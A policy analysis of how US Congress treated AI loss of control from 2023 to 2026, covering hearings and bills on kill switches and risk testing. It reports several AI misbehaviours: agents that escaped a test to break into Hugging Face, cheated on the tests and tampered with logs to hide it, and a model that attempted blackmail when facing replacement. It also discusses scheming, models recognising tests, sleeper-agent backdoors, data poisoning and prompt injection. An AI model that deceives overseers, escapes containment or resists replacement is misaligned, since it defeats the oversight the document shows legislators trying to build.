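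This was the most substantial discussion of loss of control in either hearing, and it lasted one question. Hawley went next and began with "Let's talk a little bit about national security and AI". He asked where most AI chips were made and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply. Amodei tried to connect the chip supply to loss of control, saying that new American chip factories might take five to seven years and that truly autonomous AI might arrive sooner. "Yes. Good", Hawley replied, and asked about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent material for ChatGPT for between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average. Blumenthal agreed with him about American jobs and then asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI.

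He returned to loss of control when he asked about "safety brakes", a legal requirement that developers be able to shut down a system. An AI model spreading like a virus "seems a bit like science fiction", he said, but the brakes could be very important. Amodei agreed, because a model would sometimes pass its tests and later turn out to be dangerous. All three witnesses supported mandatory reporting of serious failures. Blumenthal added that the government had an obligation to invest in safety because it couldn't rely on companies to police themselves.

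Loss of control got a fair share of the July hearing, mostly in the chairman's time. One observer wrote in *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the hearing "wound up focusing a surprising amount" on existential risk. The senators' own accounts made this less apparent. The press release from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), led with Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and offshored jobs. The Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* opened by quoting his warning about controlling AI, but the first topic it covered was election security.

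### The closed forum

In December 2023, the Senate working group held its forum on "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell took part again, as did Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers talk of human extinction overhyped. It was the only Senate event of 2023 with alignment in its title, but it was closed to the public and has no public transcript. Participants' prepared statements are public, but the senators' questions aren't, so outsiders can't check whether the discussion stayed on its subject. The main public record of the forum is the working group's roadmap of May 2024.

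For much of the next two years, loss of control came up mostly in hearings on other subjects, such as a June 2025 House hearing on China.

### The Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which treats loss of control as a federal responsibility. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any of seven kinds of behavior by an AI system. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

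| The AI system... | Example |
|---|---|
| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot replies in French after its operator told it to use English |
| Deviates from its designers' or operators' rules | A sales assistant offers a bigger discount than the store allows |
| Changes operating rules or safety limits without permission | An agent raises its own spending limit |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | An agent with orders to repair one file rewrites the whole program |
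| Pursues goals its operators did not intend | An agent that should make a program faster alters the timer instead |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown | An agent turns off the software that monitors it |
| Otherwise behaves unpredictably, in a way harmful to humanity | An agent causes a large blackout through a fault nobody foresaw |

The first two rows set a very low bar, since an operator can easily correct a chatbot that answers in the wrong language. Apart from the last row's mention of harm to humanity, the bill doesn't require that a failure cause serious harm or that the system be hard to stop. A tester who followed the definition literally would count many trivial failures, and the total would be a poor measure of the danger. But the definition is easy to test, because researchers can count how often a model breaks a rule, whereas they can't count takeovers.

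The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and scheming, along with weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. Attempts also count. The list covers much more than the Romney group's licensing plan.

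The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to classified work, would do the testing. Within 90 days of enactment, it would have to set up a program offering classified tests, including attacks by "red teams", testers who act as skilled adversaries. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the Romney framework, would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

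If "artificial superintelligence" seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to propose ways of preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The sponsors defined superintelligence partly as AI that could modify itself in ways that might circumvent human control.

The bill takes a sensible approach to the concern of members who consider loss of control speculative. It would have testers "collect data on the likelihood" of incidents for each model, without assuming how likely a takeover is. A member who expects the tests to find nothing could still vote for it. A skeptic might object that the fines and mandatory disclosure would start before testers had collected any data, and an alignment researcher might worry that a scheming model would behave well during the tests.

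The ban applies only to release outside the developer's custody. A company could keep using a model internally while in violation, though the daily fine would still apply. But a system can get out of control before anyone sells it, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

The bill also authorizes no money for the program. It mentions "additional funding" only as something the department might later recommend for a permanent oversight system.

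Senators Hawley and Blumenthal described their AI evaluation bill differently to different audiences. Their memo to reporters, quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), gave "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" as examples of what the program would study. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), described a program on national security, civil liberties and labor protections. Axios saw the bill as evidence that both parties still wanted to address AI's biggest risks, even though the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

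The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the bill was introduced. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action.

### "Less Hype, More Help"

On March 3, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", on how AI can improve safety, productivity and care. The subcommittee's chairman, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had promised "real-world AI success stories" in the committee's announcement, *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd*. "Safety" here meant the safety of patients and factory workers.

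Three of the four witnesses came from companies. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, testified that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year, and that AI was already catching dangerous conditions. Brittany Ng of Siemens said industrial AI had halved machine downtime. Damion Shelton, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, warned that Chinese humanoid robots had security vulnerabilities and sent data to remote servers. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, noted that the United States had fallen short of a 2019 goal to double its funding for AI research. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reported no exchange about loss of control.

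Budd asked all four whether better access to government data would help them, and warned that China was well placed to spread AI through its economy quickly. The choice of title and witnesses had already kept loss of control out of the discussion. The topics were important, and a hearing on radiology doesn't need to cover rogue AI. But the same committee also had to decide whether the Risk Evaluation Act went any further. In February it had approved a bill by Budd and John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, to create automated laboratories that use AI.

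### Crane's question

The April 16 roundtable, where Crane asked his question about destruction, was almost the opposite. The House Oversight subcommittee had titled it "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", which suggests competition with other countries. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened it by praising a panelist's automated factories, which he compared to *Star Trek*.

Many members were worried about Anthropic's recent announcement of Mythos, a model the company was offering only to selected customers because of its apparent ability to break into major institutions. They mostly feared misuse, but Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked about the whole race to build AI. According to the article posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, the panelists stressed how quickly AI's abilities were growing and urged lawmakers to be thoughtful. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the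 advocacy group AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored key national security concerns.

Other members asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and AI's energy use. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on his constituents. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire".

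John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might prevent American forces from taking lethal action because the model had reached a "moral" conclusion against it. A weapon that refuses orders and that its operators can't override is a case of loss of control, and it would also fit the first row of Hawley and Blumenthal's definition. McGuire's concern sounds much more practical than Crane's question, perhaps because he presented it as a military problem.

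### Who takes it up

Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, held a panel on AI with researchers. He and Crane agree on little else, and the other members who have raised the subject also come from both parties. Among Democrats, Blumenthal pursued it most persistently, Lieu signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked in May 2023 how anyone could regulate AGI. Among Republicans, Hawley co-wrote the bill, and Kennedy asked his question about a berserk wing.

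The members who preferred other subjects also came from both parties. At the 2023 hearings, Klobuchar and Blackburn both asked about harms to their constituents, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was most concerned about a few companies' power over AI.

Republicans are more clearly divided among themselves. Hawley distrusts large technology companies and was willing to make them submit their models to the government. Budd and the White House mainly worry that regulation could slow the country down. Democrats differ more over which dangers deserve time, and everyday harms usually get it. In January 2026, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued against stopping states from "protecting their kids".

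A few dozen remarks at a handful of events suggest that party is a poor predictor of who raises loss of control, and that a member's committee and existing causes matter more. They can't show how all 535 members would vote. By a hearing on September 30, 2026, members could also approach loss of control as a cybersecurity issue, through the Hugging Face break-in.

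## Cybersecurity: from people misusing AI to AI acting on its own

Until the summer of 2026, members of Congress who worried about AI and cybersecurity nearly always had a human attacker in mind. Even the most automated attack they knew of was a case of people misusing AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at only a handful of decisions in each campaign. But the hackers chose the targets, deceived the model into helping and kept what it collected.

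Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. They treated the campaign as a new form of foreign attack and pressed him on how the government would defend against it.

On December 17, 2025, two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee held a joint hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud services. Representative Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, opened by recalling decades of cyberattacks by hostile nations that wanted to spy, steal intellectual property, cripple infrastructure or collect ransoms, according to Rev's transcript, *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

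Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and Google sent Royal Hansen, a security executive. In written testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), Google described an automated team that constantly attacks its Gemini model. The team looks especially for indirect prompt injections, instructions that an outsider hides in a web page or email, hoping an AI system will obey them. Google responded with layers of defense. It trains the model to resist these attacks, checks its inputs and outputs, and limits what the surrounding system allows. These defenses protect a model from people who want to turn it against its users, but if a model picked up a bad goal in training, there would be no hidden instruction to filter out.

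### The hearing of June 4, 2026

By June the worry was Anthropic's Mythos and its ability to find software flaws. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked his audience to imagine a Chinese state hacker, already inside the power grid and water systems, with a model that exploits unknown flaws "faster than any human team alive" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He also feared that a rival would copy an American model and remove its safeguards.

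Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, testified that Google had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026) also describes a group with suspected Chinese links that used an AI agent to target technology firms in Asia. The agent switched between hacking tools based on its own reasoning.

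The witnesses proposed several remedies. Joyce wanted software that continuously finds and patches flaws, and cybersecurity grants for water and power operators. Jack Cable, whose company secures AI-written code, pointed out that only 6 percent of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed with Mythos had been fixed. He asked Congress to fund a multibillion-dollar nonprofit effort to rewrite widely used open-source software to eliminate whole classes of flaws. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended more information sharing and harder tests of models' hacking ability. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, was more worried about government surveillance and wanted tighter limits on the data agencies collect.

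Most of these remedies work whether the attacker is a person or an AI acting on its own. Patching a server, for example, helps against both. But members discussed the remedies as defenses against people. Ogles described AI agents as a new "attack surface", meaning something intruders can exploit.

Two remarks went beyond misuse to failures by AI itself. Meserole warned in his written statement, which the committee published with Joyce's, that agents bring "probabilistic, hard-to-predict failures" that older security methods were never designed to handle. He called agent security an open research problem and suggested limiting each agent to the access its task needs. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked who would be responsible under current law if an AI system guarding a city's water network mistook a healthy machine for a compromised one and shut it off. Guariglia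 replied, "I don't know."

Ramirez's example involves an honest mistake rather than an attack or an agent pursuing a goal of its own, but it raises the same legal problem, which senators returned to in September. The House Homeland Security Committee's summary of the June hearing, *ICYMI* (2026), led with the need for American leadership in AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the figures that Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, later gave the Senate. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, and roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the 10,000 took part in compromising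 Hugging Face.

This could be a loss of control or a badly run test. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". A skeptic could say that OpenAI told its agents to hack and failed to contain them properly, which would be an ordinary security failure that calls for a better sandbox.

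The evidence that the agents were doing more than following an instruction to hack comes from their other behavior. Painter testified that they found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. He called the break-in "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". METR concluded in its August report that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. An instruction to hack explains why they were hacking, but not why they covered up how they had done their tasks.

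Loss of control also requires that people cannot reliably correct or stop the system, and on this point the case is more mixed. Congressman Ted Lieu wrote in *AI models are escaping their cages* that the models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. But Hugging Face's staff had detected and disrupted the intrusion by the time OpenAI got in touch, so people could stop these agents once they noticed them. The incident was far from a takeover, but OpenAI did lose control of its agents for some days.

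The break-in did change how the danger fared under the tests that legislators use. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalled that people had often shrugged off earlier predictions as hypothetical or alarmist, and that some security experts had expected nothing to change until AI had its own Three Mile Island. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told the magazine that nobody had intended the break-in, that no person had been overseeing the agents' actions, and that the harm was real. The danger now had a precedent. It also had a plausible owner, because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, already helps organizations that hackers attack. (CISA is a different body from CAISI, the AI testing office.)

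### Old words for a new event

Members took a while to find words for the break-in. Cantwell raised it at a Senate hearing about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In the quotation the Senate Commerce Committee published, she described a model that "broke out of the sandbox", then moved directly to AI that designs viruses and toxins. She used both to argue for federal testing of frontier models. Testing could help with either danger, but checking whether a model helps a terrorist doesn't show whether it will escape its test environment.

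Ogles and Ramirez wrote to Sam Altman on July 31, eight weeks after their hearing on human hackers, and asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, they first raised loss of control. They were concerned that the models "overcame controls put in place" to prevent autonomous activity, and that OpenAI seemed to have missed it in real time. They then discussed the limits of guardrails "intended to prevent the misuse of AI models", although nobody had misused these models. They had a good practical reason to do so, because the restrictions that keep a model from helping a hacker can also keep it from helping the victim investigate. But a model that refuses hackers' requests may still break out of a test.

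Later details made it harder to describe what had happened as people misusing AI. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating and produced a 91-page report. OpenAI gave them access voluntarily, and no law required it to publish so much. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about a "more sprawling and significant campaign to evade its safeguards and monitoring" than OpenAI had first disclosed. He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing, and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit and more prone to deception.

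The next day Hawley opened an investigation. As chairman of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, he had jurisdiction that the 2023 Judiciary hearings had lacked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" in his letter because its staff hadn't acted more drastically once they knew. He also noted that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI the same day to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.

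Van Hollen asked for the agencies that deal with hackers to handle the problem. Hawley wrote about a break-in and human extinction in the same letter, which few members had done before.

### "Rogue AI"

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on September 30. Altman declined to attend. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. The day before the hearing, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump, and several signed voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

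Hawley's emphasis had shifted since his letter. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure AI would go as far as causing extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by agents. He treated an agent as a product whose maker should pay for the damage it causes. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said that if a company makes an agent recklessly and it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

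Legislators tend to look for a culprit, and criminal law usually requires that someone meant to do harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said this standard assumes a human perpetrator. Product law, by contrast, has long dealt with harm that nobody intended. Ohm thought state negligence and product liability claims might already cover the Hugging Face case, along with laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. But he expected years of confusing court decisions and preferred a new statute. He recommended strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it was careless, when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He also raised the idea of letting consumers sue developers under the main federal anti-hacking law.

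Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that policymakers don't know how many incidents there are, because companies may never report them. This limits how well liability can work in practice, since a victim who never learns that an AI agent was responsible has nobody to sue. Kim doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough, and wanted to be sure they weren't "just empty declarations".

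Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers already see models "scheming", which he described as knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals, and that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. He wanted Congress to require embedded evaluations, in which qualified outsiders get employee-level access throughout development. He also wanted developers to keep a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a task, readable so that people can monitor it.

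At the homeland security hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months", Hobbhahn answered. The previous year, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that they couldn't fully follow. When Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such a system, Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Researchers could train other models to translate, but that seemed "very brittle".

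Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now directs the AI Futures Project, looked furthest ahead. He described companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", and expected future swarms of agents to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He wanted developers to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research. Control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is untrustworthy. Kokotajlo also suggested requiring developers to put fewer resources into AI self-improvement.

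Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, told the senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered the attacker toward the plant's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its factory-set credentials. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on such systems, not necessarily inventing new ones. Many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff, money and visibility to watch their networks. He asked for updated laws on sharing threat information and a clearer federal contact for operators under attack. Although the hearing was titled "Rogue AI", his example belonged to the older category of people misusing AI.

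The proposals offered little for research. Hobbhahn said that capabilities were outpacing breakthroughs in alignment science, and wanted AI training to become as predictable as other kinds of engineering. Kokotajlo's disclosure rule would show how much companies spend on the problem. But in the accounts by Liu, LaCasse and Roll Call, no witness asked Congress to pay for alignment research, and the only shortage of money a witness described was at the utilities. Embedded evaluators and stricter liability would push companies to do more safety work, and might get more of it done than a federal grant program would, but neither would pay a university laboratory to study why models deceive.

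The senators mostly drew conclusions that matched their existing concerns. Ernst, who had written to Cairncross about Chinese hackers in December, wanted to strengthen safeguards while continuing to innovate. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, described policymakers as "between a rock and a hard place", and much of the questioning turned to whether American restraint would help China. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, raised fraud and harm to children, then asked about incident reporting. Blumenthal urged his colleagues to support the Risk Evaluation Act, which he had written with Hawley a year earlier and which was the only measure before the subcommittee's members that would have the government itself test for loss of control.

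### The Kill Switch Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack. Two earlier House bills deal with loss of control more directly.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The draft is dated July 13, so the sponsors did not write it in response to the break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

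The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would assign responsibility for AI loss of control to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It would amend the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through CISA's director. A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. If the secretary decided one had occurred, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

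The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting monitoring or shutdown, and getting unauthorized access to its own weights. This is much narrower than the definition in the Risk Evaluation Act, which might cover a chatbot that answered in the wrong language. Other covered incidents include hiding an intention from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage.

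Both the general definition and the one for loss of control apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion seems reasonable, because researchers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and a successful experiment could otherwise trigger a shutdown order. But it makes the bill a poor fit for the event that drew attention to it.

| What the Kill Switch Act requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
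|---|---|
| Training used more than $100 million of computing | Very likely for OpenAI's leading models |
| The company offers the system to outsiders | Not for the unreleased model that took part |
| The system earned at least $500 million the year before | Not for the unreleased model |
| The system pursued a goal nobody intended | Yes |
| This happened outside structured testing | Arguable, since it began in a test and ended on another company's computers |

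The government could argue that the agents' actions were no longer red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on the test. Some of the agents also ran on models OpenAI had already released, so the bill's exclusion for testing might not cover the whole incident. A court could rule for either side. The simplest fix would be for the bill to count a system's escape from a test, even though it does not count the system's behavior inside the test.

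The bill would have CISA publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but it contains no money for research, including research on whether a shutdown command would work on a model that resisted it. The requirement to "maintain a technical capability" depends on engineers knowing how to build one. They mostly do for today's models, which run in a company's own data centers, but they could not shut down a copy on somebody else's machine.

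### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's bill, H.R. 9925, addresses the problem through audits. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Romney framework and the Risk Evaluation Act use the same figure. Congressman Jay Obernolte described requirements that grow with the developer's size: published information on models, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments. None of these is a research program, and developers would pay for the annual audits.

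Loss of control appears twice in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers must manage "catastrophic risks", which include a model "evading control" of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The list also includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also be ready to identify and respond to "critical safety incidents", which include "loss of control of such model". The act does not define this phrase or set a minimum harm for it.

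Without a definition, a company could claim that it never lost control of agents it eventually switched off. But that line also doesn't exclude tests, so the Hugging Face break-in would be easier to bring under this bill than under the Kill Switch Act. The sponsors excluded evaluations from a neighboring item, on models that deceive their developers, but only evaluations designed to bring out that behavior.

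The bill covers containment less fully. A developer's framework must cover cybersecurity, but that clause is meant to keep outsiders from altering or taking the model's weights. The list of required contents does not include measures to keep a model inside its test environment, which is the most obvious addition after July.

Obernolte had also worked on AI incidents as a cybersecurity issue. In 2024 he joined Democrats Deborah Ross and Don Beyer on the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have directed NIST to add AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities. Such a database is useful when a flaw has a known location and somebody can patch it, but a model's tendency to cheat can't be fixed by changing a line of code.

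### Where the bills stand

By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu called it "a common sense idea" and wants to pass it in the lame-duck session, before this Congress ends in early January. He may have more influence soon, since House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18.

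LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. Its main obstacle, which has little to do with rogue agents, is that the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Lieu opposes any federal standard that limits how strict state rules can be. On November 19 Trahan's office published a revised outline that would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month. Lieu was also drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

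### Keeping intruders out and finding out why

Hugging Face's security staff detected and disrupted an intruder without needing to know whether it was a Chinese officer, a teenager or an AI agent trying to learn how a test was scored. In each case, defenders close the flaw, reset the passwords and watch for the next attempt. Gaudette's utility in Monterrey stopped an AI-assisted attack by doing something a non-specialist with a manual could do. Much of what the June and September witnesses asked Congress to fund is work of this kind, which would also hinder rogue AI agents.

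The METR and Redwood investigators started with the messages the agents had sent and the reasoning they had written down, because they wanted to know why hundreds of agents had joined an attack that nobody ordered. A researcher could go further by rerunning the test with a change, such as telling the agents at the start how it was scored, to see whether the cheating stopped. It would be harder to then work out what in training had taught the agents to hide the cheating, and whether a different reward would have taught them not to hide it.

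The two jobs overlap in monitoring, since agents that tamper with logs are a problem for both. A defender can also fairly argue that containment is available now, while nobody knows when alignment research will produce a reliable fix.

If OpenAI had built a perfect sandbox, Hugging Face would have been safe, but the agents would still have been inclined to cheat and cover it up. A bank that later used the same model to reconcile accounts would have given it a login and permission to change records, so the model could have cheated there without escaping a sandbox.

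## Espionage and the race with China

Few committees have held hearings on AI escaping human control, but the subject sometimes comes up in hearings on China, which several committees have held. Speakers at these hearings describe AI as something an adversary might steal, tamper with or build first. They often conflate these three dangers, although each calls for different research.

### Three claims about China

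John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in an opening statement that China is willing to "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot" (quoted in the South China Morning Post). At a July 2026 hearing, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's spy ministry would now be "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, 2026).

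Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, described China's methods of taking American AI technology to Moolenaar's committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026). Chinese companies open fraudulent accounts, put huge numbers of questions to an American model and train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Spies also take trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of them. A model's weights are the most valuable target, because a thief who has them doesn't have to pay to train the model.

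If theft is the problem, it makes sense to fund research on protecting model weights, such as better access controls and ways to catch disloyal employees. Some of this research also helps with loss of control, since access controls that keep a spy from copying a model out of a data center can also keep the model from copying itself out. But protecting the weights doesn't prevent a model from deceiving its owner.

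China might also tamper with a model instead of stealing it. In 2025 a researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. The text gave users a hidden way around R1's safety restrictions. Mahmood asked the committee to imagine what Chinese intelligence, with far more money and people on the inside, could do to an American model. He cited an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those models are much smaller than frontier models, but the number of documents needed did not grow with model size. Research is needed on detecting planted behavior before anyone relies on a model.

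The fear that China will reach AGI first leads to a third kind of spending. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its recommendations. People most worried about this danger usually ask for power plants, chips and faster work on AI's abilities. They have no particular reason to fund alignment research unless they also ask whether the winner could control the AGI it built.

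### The House hearing of June 2025

Moolenaar's committee announced its hearing of June 25, 2025, as an examination of how the United States could outpace authoritarian regimes (*Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge*, 2025). At the hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* that he said showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", according to the official transcript (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

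He also said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". This fear of a state using machines it controls is nearly the opposite of the fear in the film, where nobody controls the machines. Krishnamoorthi then returned to the fear of uncontrolled AI. He wanted no AI released, American or Chinese, until people knew it was safe, and he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

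Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who later spoke at the April 2026 roundtable, said the United States was in one race with China for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He urged Congress to create a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. Three months later, Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act proposed classified tests for both. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, Beall also wanted a narrow dialogue with China about guardrails that each side could verify.

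Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in which the company had its newest model, Claude Opus 4, act as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model read emails implying that the firm would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the switch was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major lab behaved similarly in such extreme tests. He also said that the United States could manage the problem at home but not in China.

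Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies look for such behavior and publish what they find, whereas nobody would hear about it in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could act one way for six months and then another. Clark replied that Anthropic had shown in its research how to build such a "sleeper agent", and that one of his teams would need about a month to check an outside model for it. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

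Dunn started with an American model that had tried blackmail without being trained to, but within two questions he was asking about a Chinese model with a hidden trigger. Clark's answer to Dunn's first concern depended on companies noticing what their models do. A little over a year later, OpenAI lost control of its agents for days.

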